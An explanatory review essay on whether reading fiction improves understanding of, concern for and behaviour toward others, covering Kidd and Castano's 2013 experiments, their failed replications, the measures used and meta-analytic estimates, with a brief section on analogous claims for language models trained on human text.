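# Do stories make readers care about people? Fiction and empathy research, and what it implies for AI trained on human text

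## What does it mean to say that stories make us care?

Psychologists who research fiction and empathy study whether stories change how people understand, feel about and treat one another. Most of the studies concern reading, though a few use television drama, film or games. The idea that stories have these effects is much older than the experiments. Aristotle thought that drama could teach people about real life, and George Eliot wrote in 1856 that the greatest benefit we owe the artist is "the extension of our sympathies". In 2008, the Toronto psychologists Mar and Oatley took up Eliot's idea and proposed a mechanism for it in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*. The topic gained much of its publicity in 2013, when the journal *Science* published experiments in which reading a few pages of literary fiction seemed to make people better at recognising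 what others think and feel. In *Fiction* (2016), Keith Oatley stated the conclusion without qualification, writing that people who read fiction "improve their understanding of others".

The popular claim that fiction builds empathy combines three claims: that reading improves people's understanding of others, that it increases their concern for others, and that it changes how they treat others. These are easy to confuse because we tend to imagine that a sensitive reader is also kind. But evidence that reading improves understanding doesn't establish that it increases concern or changes behaviour. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* that people can use both empathy and insight into other minds to manipulate and deceive.

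### Understanding, feeling, caring and helping

Suppose a reader is halfway through a novel about a widow whose husband died in the spring. She still sets two places at dinner. When her daughter calls, the widow says she is eating well and seeing friends, because she wants her daughter to take a job abroad.

Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mentalizing, is the ability to work out what others think, want, believe or feel. The reader needs it to see that the widow is lying, that the daughter believes her, and that the lie has a purpose. This takes inference but no particular feeling, so a reader could follow the whole deception as they would a chess game.

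Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels, without necessarily feeling anything yourself. Here the reader recognises that the widow feels grief at the second plate, and perhaps some embarrassment at having laid it. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, likewise distinguish theory of mind, which covers mental states in general, from cognitive empathy, which covers only emotional ones. A reader could follow the lie perfectly and still mistake the widow's grief for stubbornness.

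Affective empathy is sharing another person's emotion because that person has it, and knowing that the feeling comes from them. A reader who becomes sad because the chapter brings back a parent's funeral is remembering their own loss rather than sharing a character's emotion. Affective empathy can also come before understanding, as when a reader's throat tightens at the phone call before they work out why the widow is lying.

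Concern is what people ordinarily call caring, a motive to protect or improve another's welfare for that other's sake. A reader who feels it wants somebody to go and see the widow. Mar, in *Evaluating whether stories can promote social cognition*, separates concern from shared feeling with the example of a nervous public speaker. A listener who empathises becomes nervous too, while one who sympathises feels sorry for the speaker and may be calm. So a reader can care about the widow without sharing her grief. Readers can also share her grief without feeling concern. They may find it unbearable and put the book away, a reaction psychologists call personal distress. Chang (2026) notes in the review *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* that such distress may lead to helping only as a by-product of relieving the helper's own discomfort.

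Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, such as helping, sharing or donating. Readers cannot help the widow because she does not exist, so whatever they feel for a character has to carry over to a real person. Most talk about empathy leaves out this step. In an experiment, the real person is usually a stranger with no connection to the story. People can also help without any of the earlier states. For example, a man may visit his bereaved neighbour because he promised his wife that he would.

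Researchers do not all use the words this way. Mar observes that some write "cognitive empathy" when they mean theory of mind, and Wimmer and colleagues say that empathy has no generally accepted definition. When a study reports a gain in "empathy", readers can often learn more about what changed from the measure it used than from the word.

### How researchers measure it

The usual test of understanding is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (Eyes test). Participants look at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and pick, from four words, the one that best fits what the person is thinking or feeling. Their score is the number of correct picks. In *Stories and Their Role in Social Cognition*, Black, Barnes and colleagues (2021) see the test's main strength as requiring people to perform a task, so they can't raise their score simply by wanting to look kind.

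The meaning of the score is less clear. The photographs came from magazines, so the test's creators could not check what the people in them felt. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the creators decided which answers were correct. They chose a target word for each photograph, gave 40 candidate items to 225 people, and kept an item if at least half of those people picked the target and no more than a quarter picked any one wrong word. A "correct" answer is therefore one that at least half of a British convenience sample chose. In a Chinese study, more than 60 percent of participants chose the same "wrong" word for one photograph, and the researchers changed the answer key. Higgins and colleagues also analysed nine English-language datasets, with between 558 and 9,267 people in each, and the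 36 items did not behave like measures of a single ability in any of them. That is a problem because almost everyone reports the test as a single total.

Two other criticisms matter especially for research on readers. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) warned in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion* that the test may capture the recognition of facial emotion instead of theory of mind. In the novel, that is closer to noticing that the widow looks sad than to working out why she lies. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) found in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* that scores on a short form were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately to cognitive empathy. People who read a lot know many words, and being able to tell "despondent" from "aghast" gives them an advantage on the test that doesn't come from insight into people.

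Mar partly defends the test, noting that autistic people score lower and women somewhat higher, as one would expect from a test of mentalizing. Mar adds that a link between reading and emotion recognition would be interesting in its own right. That seems fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the popular one.

For empathy and concern, researchers mostly rely on what people report about themselves. The standard questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, designed it because earlier questionnaires mixed thinking and feeling and then added everything into one score, so that nobody could tell which part influenced behaviour. Davis gave more than 50 draft statements to 452 people and found that the answers fell into four main clusters, for men and women alike. The final version has seven statements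 for each cluster, and respondents mark how well each statement describes them. The subscales, with sample statements from Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index*, are:

- Perspective taking: a habit of adopting other people's point of view, for example by "imagining how things look from their perspective".
- Empathic concern: sympathy and compassion, as in having "tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me".
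- Personal distress: discomfort at other people's extreme distress, as in "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me".
- Fantasy: a tendency to imagine oneself into stories, for example by picturing how one would feel if the events in a novel were happening to oneself.

Black and colleagues report that fiction researchers usually treat the empathic concern subscale as a measure of affective empathy. Judging by its wording, it measures something closer to concern, since people can have tender feelings for the less fortunate without sharing their emotions. The questionnaire therefore has no clean measure of shared emotion, and a result labeled "affective empathy" may be about concern, or about what people say about their concern. The fantasy subscale covers responses to stories, so a finding that keen novel readers score high on it would be nearly circular. Researchers mostly use it to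 estimate how readily a person gets absorbed.

Self-reports can be unreliable because people like to look good, and Wimmer and colleagues add that people with little empathy may be poor judges of how much they have. This questionnaire is also an odd one to use straight after a short story, because its statements describe habits. A participant who reports more frequent tender feelings than an hour ago has hardly had time to form a new habit, so a change of mood or self-image seems a likelier explanation.

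Researchers often estimate how much a person has read with the Author Recognition Test, a checklist that mixes real authors' names with false ones. People who read a lot learn authors' names, and the false names reveal guessing. Mar (2018), in *Stories and the promotion of social cognition*, describes a version given to parents. Those who recognised more children's authors had children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks, but recognising authors for adults showed no such link. The checklist is a rough measure of lifetime exposure to print. It doesn't measure how attentively people read or whether they enjoyed it, and people can recognise an author's name without having read the author's work.

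Behaviour is the outcome that matters most for the popular claim, but researchers have measured it least. An experimenter can stage a small accident and see who helps, or let participants donate part of their payment, rather than rely on people's own reports of how kind they are. But one act in a laboratory is limited evidence of how someone treats others, it doesn't reveal the motive, and participants may behave better than usual if they suspect someone is watching. Both of Mar's reviews and the chapter by Black and colleagues largely leave altruistic behaviour for future studies to measure.

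The three claims therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence. Researchers measure understanding with a performance test, though a flawed one, and concern mostly with questionnaires. A small number of experiments measure how readers treat others.

### What g and r mean

Two numbers recur throughout this literature. Hedges' g describes the difference between two groups, such as people who read a story and people who read an essay. It is the difference between their averages in units of the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. (It also includes a small correction for studies with few participants.)

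In 2024, Wimmer and colleagues pooled experiments on fiction and cognitive outcomes of all kinds and obtained an effect of g = 0.14. If scores on the Eyes test had a standard deviation of 4 points, an effect of that size would be just over half a point out of 36. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the average fiction reader would do better than about 56 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if fiction had no effect.

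A correlation, r, describes how closely two measures vary together across people. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The same researchers found r = .16 between lifetime exposure to fiction and cognitive skills. We would therefore predict that people who have read one standard deviation more fiction than average score, on average, 0.16 standard deviations above the mean on those skills. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in skill associated with reading fiction, which here is under 3 percent. By comparison, Mar cites a correlation of .60 between exposure to fiction and exposure to nonfiction, so any study of fiction readers has to separate the two.

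An r of .16 corresponds to a g of roughly 0.32, so a reader who compares r and g directly will underrate the correlation. Experiments and surveys also support different conclusions. If researchers assign people to texts at random, a difference between the groups can be an effect of the text. A correlation from a survey fits equally well with reading making people perceptive, perceptive people liking novels, or something else, such as education, causing both.

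Small effects are consistent with the theory as Mar sets it out. The average effect in psychology is about r = .25. Social skill has many other sources, from genes to family life, and stories are at best a minor one. Mar therefore expects stories to have effects between .08 and .25. This expectation is sensible, but experimenters need large samples to distinguish effects of that size from zero.

### Four accounts of how reading could work

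The oldest account in this research is that stories give readers practice at social life. Mar and Oatley argue that fiction simulates social life in two senses. Readers experience thoughts and feelings that fit the story's events, and the story is also a simplified model of how people affect one another, much as a weather model includes air pressure and wind but leaves out most other detail. Oatley (2008), in *The mind's flight simulator*, called fiction a simulation that runs on minds. The comparison with flight simulators caught on, and Oatley repeated it in Scientific American, suggesting that people might gain social experience from novels as pilots gain practice in a simulator.

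Mar later argued that the practice account holds only if stories represent the social world, readers use their social abilities to follow them, and those abilities improve with use. If so, the effect should grow with the amount people read, and a single short story should have almost no effect. Mar compares the typical experiment, with one text and a test straight afterwards, to having people smoke one cigarette and then checking them for cancer. By this reasoning, the results of short experiments cannot count for or against the practice account.

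Practice also works best with feedback, as Mar concedes, and stories offer little. A reader can misjudge a character and keep reading without finding out, unlike a trainee pilot, who learns at once of misjudging the runway. For this reason, Mar expects any benefit to build up slowly, over years of reading.

Mar suggests why a short experiment might succeed even if one story cannot train anybody. A story may put readers into a "social-processing mind-set", in which they are temporarily more interested in other people's mental states and more willing to think about them. Wimmer and colleagues identify this with priming, the finding that using a mental process makes it easier to use again soon afterwards. Readers in this state are paying more attention but have not become better judges of people. The effect should therefore appear immediately after reading, be gone a week later, and be no larger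 after a whole novel than after ten pages.

Other researchers emphasize transportation, a reader's absorption in a story through attention, imagery and feeling. If absorption causes the change, only absorbed readers should change, and an average over all readers could hide a real effect in some of them. How absorbed people become depends partly on their prior experience. Mar and Oatley describe a study in which people read about a gay man at a fraternity reunion. Readers who had gay friends or relatives, or who knew fraternity life, reported more transportation than the others.

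This makes the account difficult to test, because experimenters can randomly assign which text people read but not how absorbed they become. If absorbed readers are more compassionate afterward, they may have been more compassionate before they started reading, and that may be why the story absorbed them.

The remaining account is that readers learn from a story's content, so it matters a great deal which story they read. Black and colleagues draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people learn by watching what happens to others. Readers are more likely to adopt a character's standards if those standards work out well for the character. In one study they cite, children between 3 and 7 behaved more honestly after a story that stressed the good consequences of telling the truth than after stories about truth-telling that left the consequences out. The effects should then depend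 on which behavior turns out well in the story. A novel in which the widow's lie turns out for the best might make readers more comfortable with kind lies, and a novel in which cruelty is rewarded could leave them morally worse.

In Mar's broader version, readers also learn facts about people from stories, such as that frustrated people may take their anger out on the wrong person. Mar thinks readers probably do learn such things, partly because in experiments they readily pick up falsehoods that researchers plant in fiction. This support is awkward because it suggests that readers absorb what a story contains whether or not it is true.

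These accounts can all be partly right, but some bear more directly on the popular claim than others. Practice and the temporary mindset mainly explain understanding. Moving from understanding to concern or helping takes a further step, and Wimmer and colleagues argue that better social skills are not enough for it, though a reader who already wants to be good might use them. Learning from content needs no such step, because readers can pick up an attitude or a way of acting directly, but what they pick up may not be good.

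### The same claims about language models

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing, including novels, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever piece of text comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled role. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for the answers that developers want. A model in pretraining goes through far more stories than any person could read, and it will predict the widow's words to her daughter better if it somehow keeps track of what she knows, wants and feels. So the three claims about readers have counterparts for models. Training on human text might improve a model's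 grasp of people, it might produce something like concern for them, and it might change how the model treats them. The measures used with readers work less well for models. A model's answers to a questionnaire about its tender feelings are more text of the kind it learned to predict, so researchers have to rely more on its behaviour than they would with a human reader.

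## Does reading one literary passage make people better at reading minds?

The claim that reading a few pages of literary fiction can improve people's understanding of others comes mainly from the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano. Their 2013 paper in *Science*, reprinted with notes for students in Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, reported five experiments. In each, people read a short text and then immediately took a test of theory of mind.

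Kidd and Castano expected only literary fiction to have the effect. In their view, the characters in a typical thriller or romance are consistent and predictable, so readers can follow the plot without thinking much about anyone's inner life. Literary fiction has gaps and competing viewpoints, so readers have to work out what the characters think and feel. Nobody has a good measure of how literary a text is, so Kidd and Castano relied mostly on prize juries. Their literary texts were by award-winning or canonical writers, and their popular texts were Amazon bestsellers or stories from an anthology of genre fiction.

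| Experiment | People | Literary texts compared with | Tests | Result for literary readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | Magazine articles | Eyes test, false-belief task | Higher on the Eyes test, no difference on false beliefs |
| 2 | 114 | Bestsellers, no reading | Emotions in whole faces, false-belief task | Fewer errors on faces (overall effect marginal), no difference on false beliefs |
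| 3 | 69 | Popular stories | Eyes test | Higher |
| 4 | 72 | Popular stories | Eyes test, Yoni task | Higher on both |
| 5 | 356 | Popular stories, no reading | Eyes test, Yoni task | Higher on the Eyes test, and on the easier Yoni items only |

The first experiment compared literary stories by Chekhov, Don DeLillo and Lydia Davis with articles about the potato, bamboo and a common bird. That comparison can't separate the effect of literature from that of any other writing about people, so the later experiments used popular fiction instead of articles. In the fifth, people read either a prize-winning story such as Alice Munro's "Corrie" or an older genre story by a writer such as Dashiell Hammett or Robert Heinlein.

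In the false-belief task, participants judge how likely a character is to act on a belief that the participants know is wrong. Almost everyone did well on it, so it was unlikely to show a difference. In the Yoni task, a cartoon face looks towards one of four pictures, and participants complete a sentence such as "John is thinking of ___". Harder items involve what one character thinks or feels about another's thoughts or feelings. On the easier items in the fifth experiment, literary readers got 98 percent right, popular readers 96 percent and people who read nothing 97 percent. These differences were statistically significant but tiny.

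The paper became famous for its result on the Eyes test. In the fifth experiment, participants who read literary fiction scored 1.25 points higher, out of 36, than those who read popular fiction. Kidd and Castano called their findings preliminary, but their title, *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*, had no such qualification.

### How strong was the original evidence?

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the texts had no effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if p is below .05. After Kidd and Castano controlled for characteristics such as age and education, the p-values for the four experiments that used the Eyes test were .05, .04, .05 and .06.

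It is odd that all four results fall so close to the significance threshold. Samur, Tops and Koole (2017), in *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?*, estimated that each of the original experiments had a 45 to 63 percent chance of detecting an effect. At those rates, all four would succeed between 4 and 16 percent of the time. Kidd and Castano may have been lucky, or flexible choices in the analysis may have helped them reach significance.

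Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, examined the same problem with a p-curve, which shows how a set of significant p-values is distributed. If an effect is real, very small p-values should outnumber those just under .05. Of the four original comparisons between literary and popular fiction, one narrowly missed significance, and the other three had p-values of roughly .01, .04 and .05. They concluded that the set had inadequate evidential value or none. Three p-values are very few for a p-curve, and they treated the result as a reason to repeat the experiment rather than as a refutation.

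### Did anyone get the same result?

Samur and colleagues ran four replications between October 2013 and March 2014. Like Kidd and Castano, they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and used the original literary texts and the Eyes test.

Samur and colleagues' first experiment, with 156 people, compared literary stories with the nonfiction articles from the original study and found no significant difference. The second, with 231 people, added popular fiction. The people who read the articles did slightly better than readers of either kind of fiction, but only the difference from popular fiction readers was significant. In the third, 325 people answered half of the Eyes test before reading and the whole test afterwards. The story made no difference to how their scores changed, but the groups' scores had already differed somewhat before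 reading. Kidd and Castano did not test people beforehand, so they could not have detected such a difference. For the fourth experiment, with 294 people, Samur and colleagues registered their plan in advance and again found no effect.

An analysis pooling all 1,006 people had at least a 91 percent chance of detecting even the smallest of the original effects. It found no advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction (p = .85), articles or no reading.

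In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, Panero, Weisberg and colleagues (2016) independently reached the same result. Three research groups randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Those who read literary fiction did not score significantly higher on the Eyes test than any other group. Co-author Thalia Goldstein told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016) that the finding concerned the half hour in which they tested people. The experiment did not test what years of reading might do.

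Kidd and Castano objected in a published critique of this replication that Panero's team had included people who did not read the texts and people who never took the Author Recognition Test, and that random assignment had failed. When they reanalysed the data with their own exclusions, literary readers did score significantly higher than popular readers. Panero and colleagues replied in *No support for the claim* (2017) that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern.

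Both sides can be right about the numbers. In the original fifth experiment, literary readers also did better than people who read nothing. That comparison would show an improvement, because a gap between literary and popular readers could equally mean that the popular stories lowered scores.

The complaint about people who did not read is reasonable, since a story can't affect someone who skipped it. But excluding people after random assignment can bias the comparison. People who rush through a story probably rush through the photographs too, so removing them makes the reading groups more careful on average. The group that read nothing keeps its careless members, because they had no text to rush through. If more people skim one kind of story than the other, the two reading groups are no longer comparable either.

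### One dataset, two answers

Van Kuijk and colleagues ran the most favourable independent replication, repeating the literary and popular conditions of Kidd and Castano's fifth experiment with the same six stories. They analysed data from 393 people, using the original exclusion rules. People who read a literary story averaged 27.68 on the Eyes test and those who read a popular story averaged 26.22, a slightly larger gap than in the original experiment.

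On the Yoni test, literary readers did better on items about what the cartoon character was thinking but not on items about what he felt. If the stories had improved people's reading of emotion, as the Eyes test result suggests, the improvement should have appeared on the emotional items. Perhaps those items were too easy and too unreliable to show it.

The team had already published an analysis of the same data, in Dutch, in 2015. It excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any page, rather than anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds per page, and differed in some smaller ways. The effect did not appear in that analysis. If people who skimmed were obscuring a real effect, I would expect the stricter rule to make it clearer, because it removes more of them.

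FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists six attempts, of which four failed, one had mixed results and one succeeded. The success is van Kuijk and colleagues' paper, and one of the failures is the Dutch article. Both report on the same participants, so the atlas counts them once as a success and once as a failure.

The design also allows other explanations. Van Kuijk and colleagues posted each story as a separate task under the same description, and participants picked one, so the assignment was not strictly random. The popular stories were also about 2,100 words longer on average, so their readers may have been more tired or bored when they reached the photographs. Kidd and Castano used the same six stories in their fifth experiment, so the difference in length affects their result too.

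Three stories also can't represent a whole kind of writing. A contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log objected in *"Literary" vs. "popular" fiction again* (2016) that Kidd and Castano had drawn conclusions about broad categories from a few texts they had picked themselves. In van Kuijk and colleagues' replication, readers' average scores ranged from 27.2 to 28.2 across the literary stories and from 25.8 to 27.0 across the popular ones. The lowest average for a literary story was only about a quarter of a point above the highest for a popular one, so a different selection could easily have changed the result.

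### The later attempts

The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues included the original paper in a 2018 project that retested 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. They failed to reproduce the result in their first round of data collection, and again after collecting more data. Science in the Classroom now prints a notice of the failure above the paper.

Kidd and Castano (2019), in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*, reported three preregistered replications of their own. They judged them by the "small telescopes" method, which tests whether a new study can rule out any effect large enough for the original study to have had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. One replication succeeded and two were uninformative failures, which neither found the effect nor ruled it out. Kidd and Castano also measured how much weight readers gave to people's intentions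 when making moral judgments. Literary fiction raised this in one experiment, made no significant difference in another and lowered it in the third.

Another part of the theory had more support. In two of the experiments, readers saw the characters in popular fiction as more predictable and stereotypic than those in literary fiction. This supports the theory's description of the texts, but not the claim that reading about less predictable characters improves people's understanding of others.

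Castano (2025) still maintains that other researchers have replicated the finding, and notes that the methods of some failed attempts are in dispute. The list of successful replications includes van Kuijk and colleagues' paper but omits the complication of the Dutch analysis. It also includes a 2022 experiment by Schwerin and Lenhart, who found no overall difference between literary and popular fiction, only an advantage among readers who felt strongly engaged.

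The large replications seem to me to deserve more weight than the original experiments.

 

The replications had far more participants than the original study, and Samur and colleagues' pooled analysis had ample power to find an effect of the size first reported. A smaller effect remains possible. When van Kuijk and colleagues combined the original results with the direct replications published by then, people who read literary fiction scored 0.79 points higher than those who read popular fiction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 1.66. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, so that average may not describe any of them well.

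### Does it matter that the text is literary?

Lenhart and Richter (2022), in *Does Reading a Single Short Story of Literary Fiction Improve Social-Cognitive Skills?*, tested the priming explanation directly. Everyone in their experiments read two texts before taking the test. One group read an article about how plants absorb dew, then DeLillo's "The Runner", a story used in the original study's first experiment. Another group read the same texts in reverse order. A third group read the dew article and then one about the potato. If the story primes people, those who had just finished it should do best, and reading the article in between should weaken or remove the benefit.

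The first experiment had 224 participants, who took the Eyes test before and after reading. Scores rose overall, probably because people were seeing the photographs for the second time, but those who had read the story did not gain more than the others. The second experiment had 408 participants, who took the test only after reading. The average scores of those who had read the story and those who had read the piece about the potato differed by 0.02 points.

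Lenhart and Richter asked comprehension questions and excluded anyone who read faster than 650 words a minute, so their result is unlikely to be due to people skipping the text. In the second experiment, they could also rule out differences of a third of a standard deviation or more between these groups, but not one as small as Wimmer and colleagues' pooled g of 0.14. They used only one story, so the objection about small selections of texts applies to their null result as well as to the positive ones.

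Schwerin, Lenhart and Richter (2025), in *Short-Term Effects of Fiction on Social-Cognitive Skills*, compared literary and popular fiction more carefully than most earlier researchers by matching the stories for topic. They took two stories that Kidd and Castano had used, Munro's literary "Corrie" and Rosamunde Pilcher's popular "Lalla", and randomly assigned 744 students to read one of them in either German or English. Average scores on the Eyes test fell between 26.1 and 26.4 in all four groups, and the literary and popular groups were statistically equivalent by the standard the researchers had set. Reading in a foreign language did not change this result.

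The students found "Corrie" much harder to follow, as expected of literary fiction. More surprisingly, they rated the two stories about equally for literary quality and thought "Lalla" was better written. They also felt more absorbed in "Lalla" and said it made them reflect more. The theory predicts more reflection from the literary story, so on this evidence a jury's verdict is a poor guide to how a text affects its readers.

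Researchers might learn more by varying one feature at a time. Schwerin and colleagues list several proposed marks of literature, including unusual language, multiple perspectives, psychologically complex characters and gaps that readers must fill. They describe a 2016 experiment in which Koopman took a passage from a novel about the loss of a child and removed its striking language but kept the events. Readers of the plain version reported less empathic understanding than readers of the original, but they were equally absorbed and identified with the characters just as much. This design holds the story constant, which comparisons between Munro and Heinlein cannot do. However, Koopman relied on readers' reports about themselves and did not test how well they understood anyone.

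Literary fiction may help only some readers, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. In the first of their three 2019 experiments, Kidd and Castano found an advantage for literary over popular fiction among people who had read a lot, but it did not reappear in the other two. In Lenhart and Richter's first experiment, frequent readers who had just finished the story gained less than frequent readers in the other groups. With enough subgroups, some differences will appear by chance, so a subgroup difference needs its own replication before it can explain why the other replications failed.

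### What would a higher score on the Eyes test mean?

Some of the disagreement may come from the test. A test's reliability, scored from 0 to 1, is how consistently its items measure the same thing, and researchers usually want at least .7. For the Eyes test, van Kuijk and colleagues obtained .68, Lenhart and Richter between .47 and .61, and Schwerin and colleagues .46. At a reliability of .46, a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups would appear as only about 0.20, so some of the failed replications could have missed a small real effect. But low reliability is also a reason to doubt the size of the original effect, because significant differences found in small experiments with noisy tests tend to be exaggerated.

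Reliability is only part of the problem, since even a consistent test can measure the wrong thing. In a review quoted by a reader of The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, Higgins and three colleagues advise researchers to stop using the Eyes test as a measure of social cognitive ability. They argue that most findings based on it lack adequate evidence that the scores mean what researchers think they mean. Their criticism goes further than those of Oakley and colleagues and Olderbak and colleagues, who argued that the test partly measures emotion recognition and vocabulary.

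Those criticisms suggest that scores could rise after reading without people getting better at reading minds. A story full of words for mental states might make the answer options easier to tell apart for a few minutes. Kidd and Castano checked for a similar possibility by counting types of words in their texts. People who read texts with more negative emotion words scored slightly higher, but the advantage of literary fiction remained after controlling for this. Samur and colleagues saw average scores fall when people retook the test, and suggested that literary fiction might make people try harder without improving their ability.

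Even a real gain on a perfect test would mean that readers understood people better, not that they cared more about them. Writers on this research often fail to distinguish the two. Zwaan (2018), one of van Kuijk's co-authors, wrote in a blog post that readers in the original study "showed more empathy in Theory of Mind (ToM) tests". But the Eyes test doesn't measure whether participants care about the people in the photographs. Someone who correctly picks "despondent" gets the same point whether they want to comfort the person, sell them something or move on to the next item.

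People's scores on the test are also only weakly related to how empathic they believe they are. In Lenhart and Richter's experiments, the correlation between the Eyes test and self-reported empathy was between .12 and .19, so the two shared less than 4 percent of their variation. Neither Lenhart and Richter nor Schwerin and colleagues found that the literary story raised self-reported empathy, though their questionnaire asked about lasting habits.

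## How large is the effect when all the experiments are pooled?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers search for every experiment that meets their criteria, preferably including unpublished ones. They convert each result to Hedges' g, so that points on the Eyes test and ratings on a questionnaire share a scale. Then they average the results, giving more weight to more precise ones. In the simplest version, an experiment with 200 people per group counts four times as much as one with 50 per group.

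Pooling is useful because most of the individual experiments are too small to detect a small effect. But it can't correct flaws that the experiments share. If most of them use a flawed test, or if the ones that found no effect were never published, the pooled estimate will be wrong in the same way but look more precise.

Kidd and Castano mainly compared literary fiction with popular fiction, whereas the meta-analyses compare fiction with nonfiction or with no reading. Fiction could therefore have an effect in the meta-analyses even if literary fiction has no advantage over popular fiction.

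### The first estimate

*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2017) pooled 14 studies that randomly assigned people to read fiction, nonfiction or nothing and then measured social cognition, meaning how people perceive, interpret and respond to social information. The studies provided 53 effect sizes from 1,615 fiction readers and 1,843 people in comparison groups. About a third of the effect sizes came from unpublished work, collected partly by writing to researchers and posting on mailing lists. Fiction readers did better by g = 0.15 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29).

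The size of this estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out one experiment with a very large effect of 1.51 only lowered the average to 0.13. The estimate's statistical significance is more fragile, since removing any one of four studies, including Kidd and Castano's original paper, pushed the p-value just above .05. For the Eyes test alone, the average was 0.13 and the confidence interval included zero.

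Dodell-Feder and Tamir concluded that reading fiction causes a small improvement in social cognition. Three quarters of their effect sizes came from measures of understanding, and most of the rest came from measures of shared emotion. Only one came from a measure of prosocial behaviour, so the average almost entirely reflects what readers can work out or say they feel.

In *Does a brief exposure to literary fiction improve social ability?*, Quinlan, Padgett and colleagues (2023) then examined whether selective reporting could explain the published results. They applied a p-curve, the method van Kuijk's team had used on Kidd and Castano's experiments, to 13 studies, eight of which were also in the earlier meta-analysis. A p-curve uses only significant results, which left 10 of the 22 key tests. Those ten had evidential value, meaning they would be surprising if every true effect were exactly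 zero, but the evidential value disappeared when one outlying experiment was removed. Quinlan and colleagues called the conclusion "not very robust" and wanted more experiments before anyone drew substantial conclusions.

### Seventy experiments

By 2024, Wimmer and colleagues had pooled five times as many experiments, with 371 effect sizes from just over 11,000 people. They registered their plan in advance and included outcomes beyond social cognition, such as factual knowledge and moral judgment. The average effect was almost the same as before.

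| Results pooled | Effect sizes | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 371 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Empathy | 106 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Mentalizing | 80 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Outgroup judgments | 52 | 0.14 | -0.07 to 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 44 | 0.11 | -0.10 to 0.32 |
| Moral cognition | 79 | 0.08 | -0.03 to 0.18 |
| Fiction compared with nonfiction | 269 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
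| Fiction compared with no reading | 70 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Published experiments | 267 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished experiments | 104 | 0.04 | -0.11 to 0.18 |

The results varied a lot. Wimmer and colleagues estimated that 72 percent of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences rather than chance, and Dodell-Feder and Tamir had estimated 71 percent. The average of 0.14 could therefore come from some experiments with sizeable effects and many with none.

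Some of the variation came from the comparison group. The effect of reading a story was significantly larger when the comparison group read nothing (0.23) than when it read nonfiction (0.10). The larger figure includes the effect of reading anything at all, so 0.10 is the better estimate of the effect of fiction itself. Even this smaller effect may not depend on the text being invented, because nearly all the fiction in these experiments told a story, and a true story might have worked as well.

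The estimates in the table are too imprecise to show whether fiction has a smaller effect on moral thinking than on empathy and mentalizing. Wimmer and colleagues write that only empathy and mentalizing seem to benefit, but when they compared the outcomes with one another, none of the differences was significant. The estimate for judgments about outgroups, meaning groups that the reader doesn't belong to, is almost identical to the one for mentalizing, and is non-significant only because its confidence interval is wider. The estimate for moral cognition is lower, but its interval extends to 0.18, which is above the estimates for both empathy and mentalizing.

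Moral cognition also differs from concern for others. In one task in this category, people rate how permissible an action is when it caused harm or when the person acting expected it to. Someone could get better at such judgments without caring more about anybody.

A different problem with the empathy category is that it includes the Eyes test. Wimmer and colleagues put it there because they treat emotion recognition as part of empathy and accept Oakley and colleagues' argument that the test measures emotion recognition. Dodell-Feder and Tamir counted the same test as mentalizing. The same scores can therefore be used as evidence that fiction increases empathy in one meta-analysis and that it improves mentalizing in the other.

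The empathy category also includes the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, so the 0.16 averages effects on both people's skill at labelling expressions and their self-reported tender feelings. Neither that figure nor any other row in the table is an estimate of how much fiction increases concern.

Of the effect sizes, 44 percent relied on self-report. These had a larger average (0.18) than those from performance tests (0.11), but the difference was not significant.

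### Does a longer text have a larger effect?

The practice explanation predicts that longer texts have larger effects. Wimmer and colleagues tested this across reading assignments of 273 to about 350,000 words and found no relation between length and effect, which fits the priming explanation better.

The test was weak, though. Although the assignments varied widely in length, the middle half had between 1,500 and 6,000 words, or roughly five to twenty pages. Comparing five pages with twenty can't show whether years of reading make a difference. Studies with much longer assignments have given inconsistent results. In Dodell-Feder and Tamir's pool, the only study that assigned an entire book produced some of the largest effects, but *The impact of fiction reading* (2023), a four-week randomised study, found no new evidence that fiction improves social outcomes.

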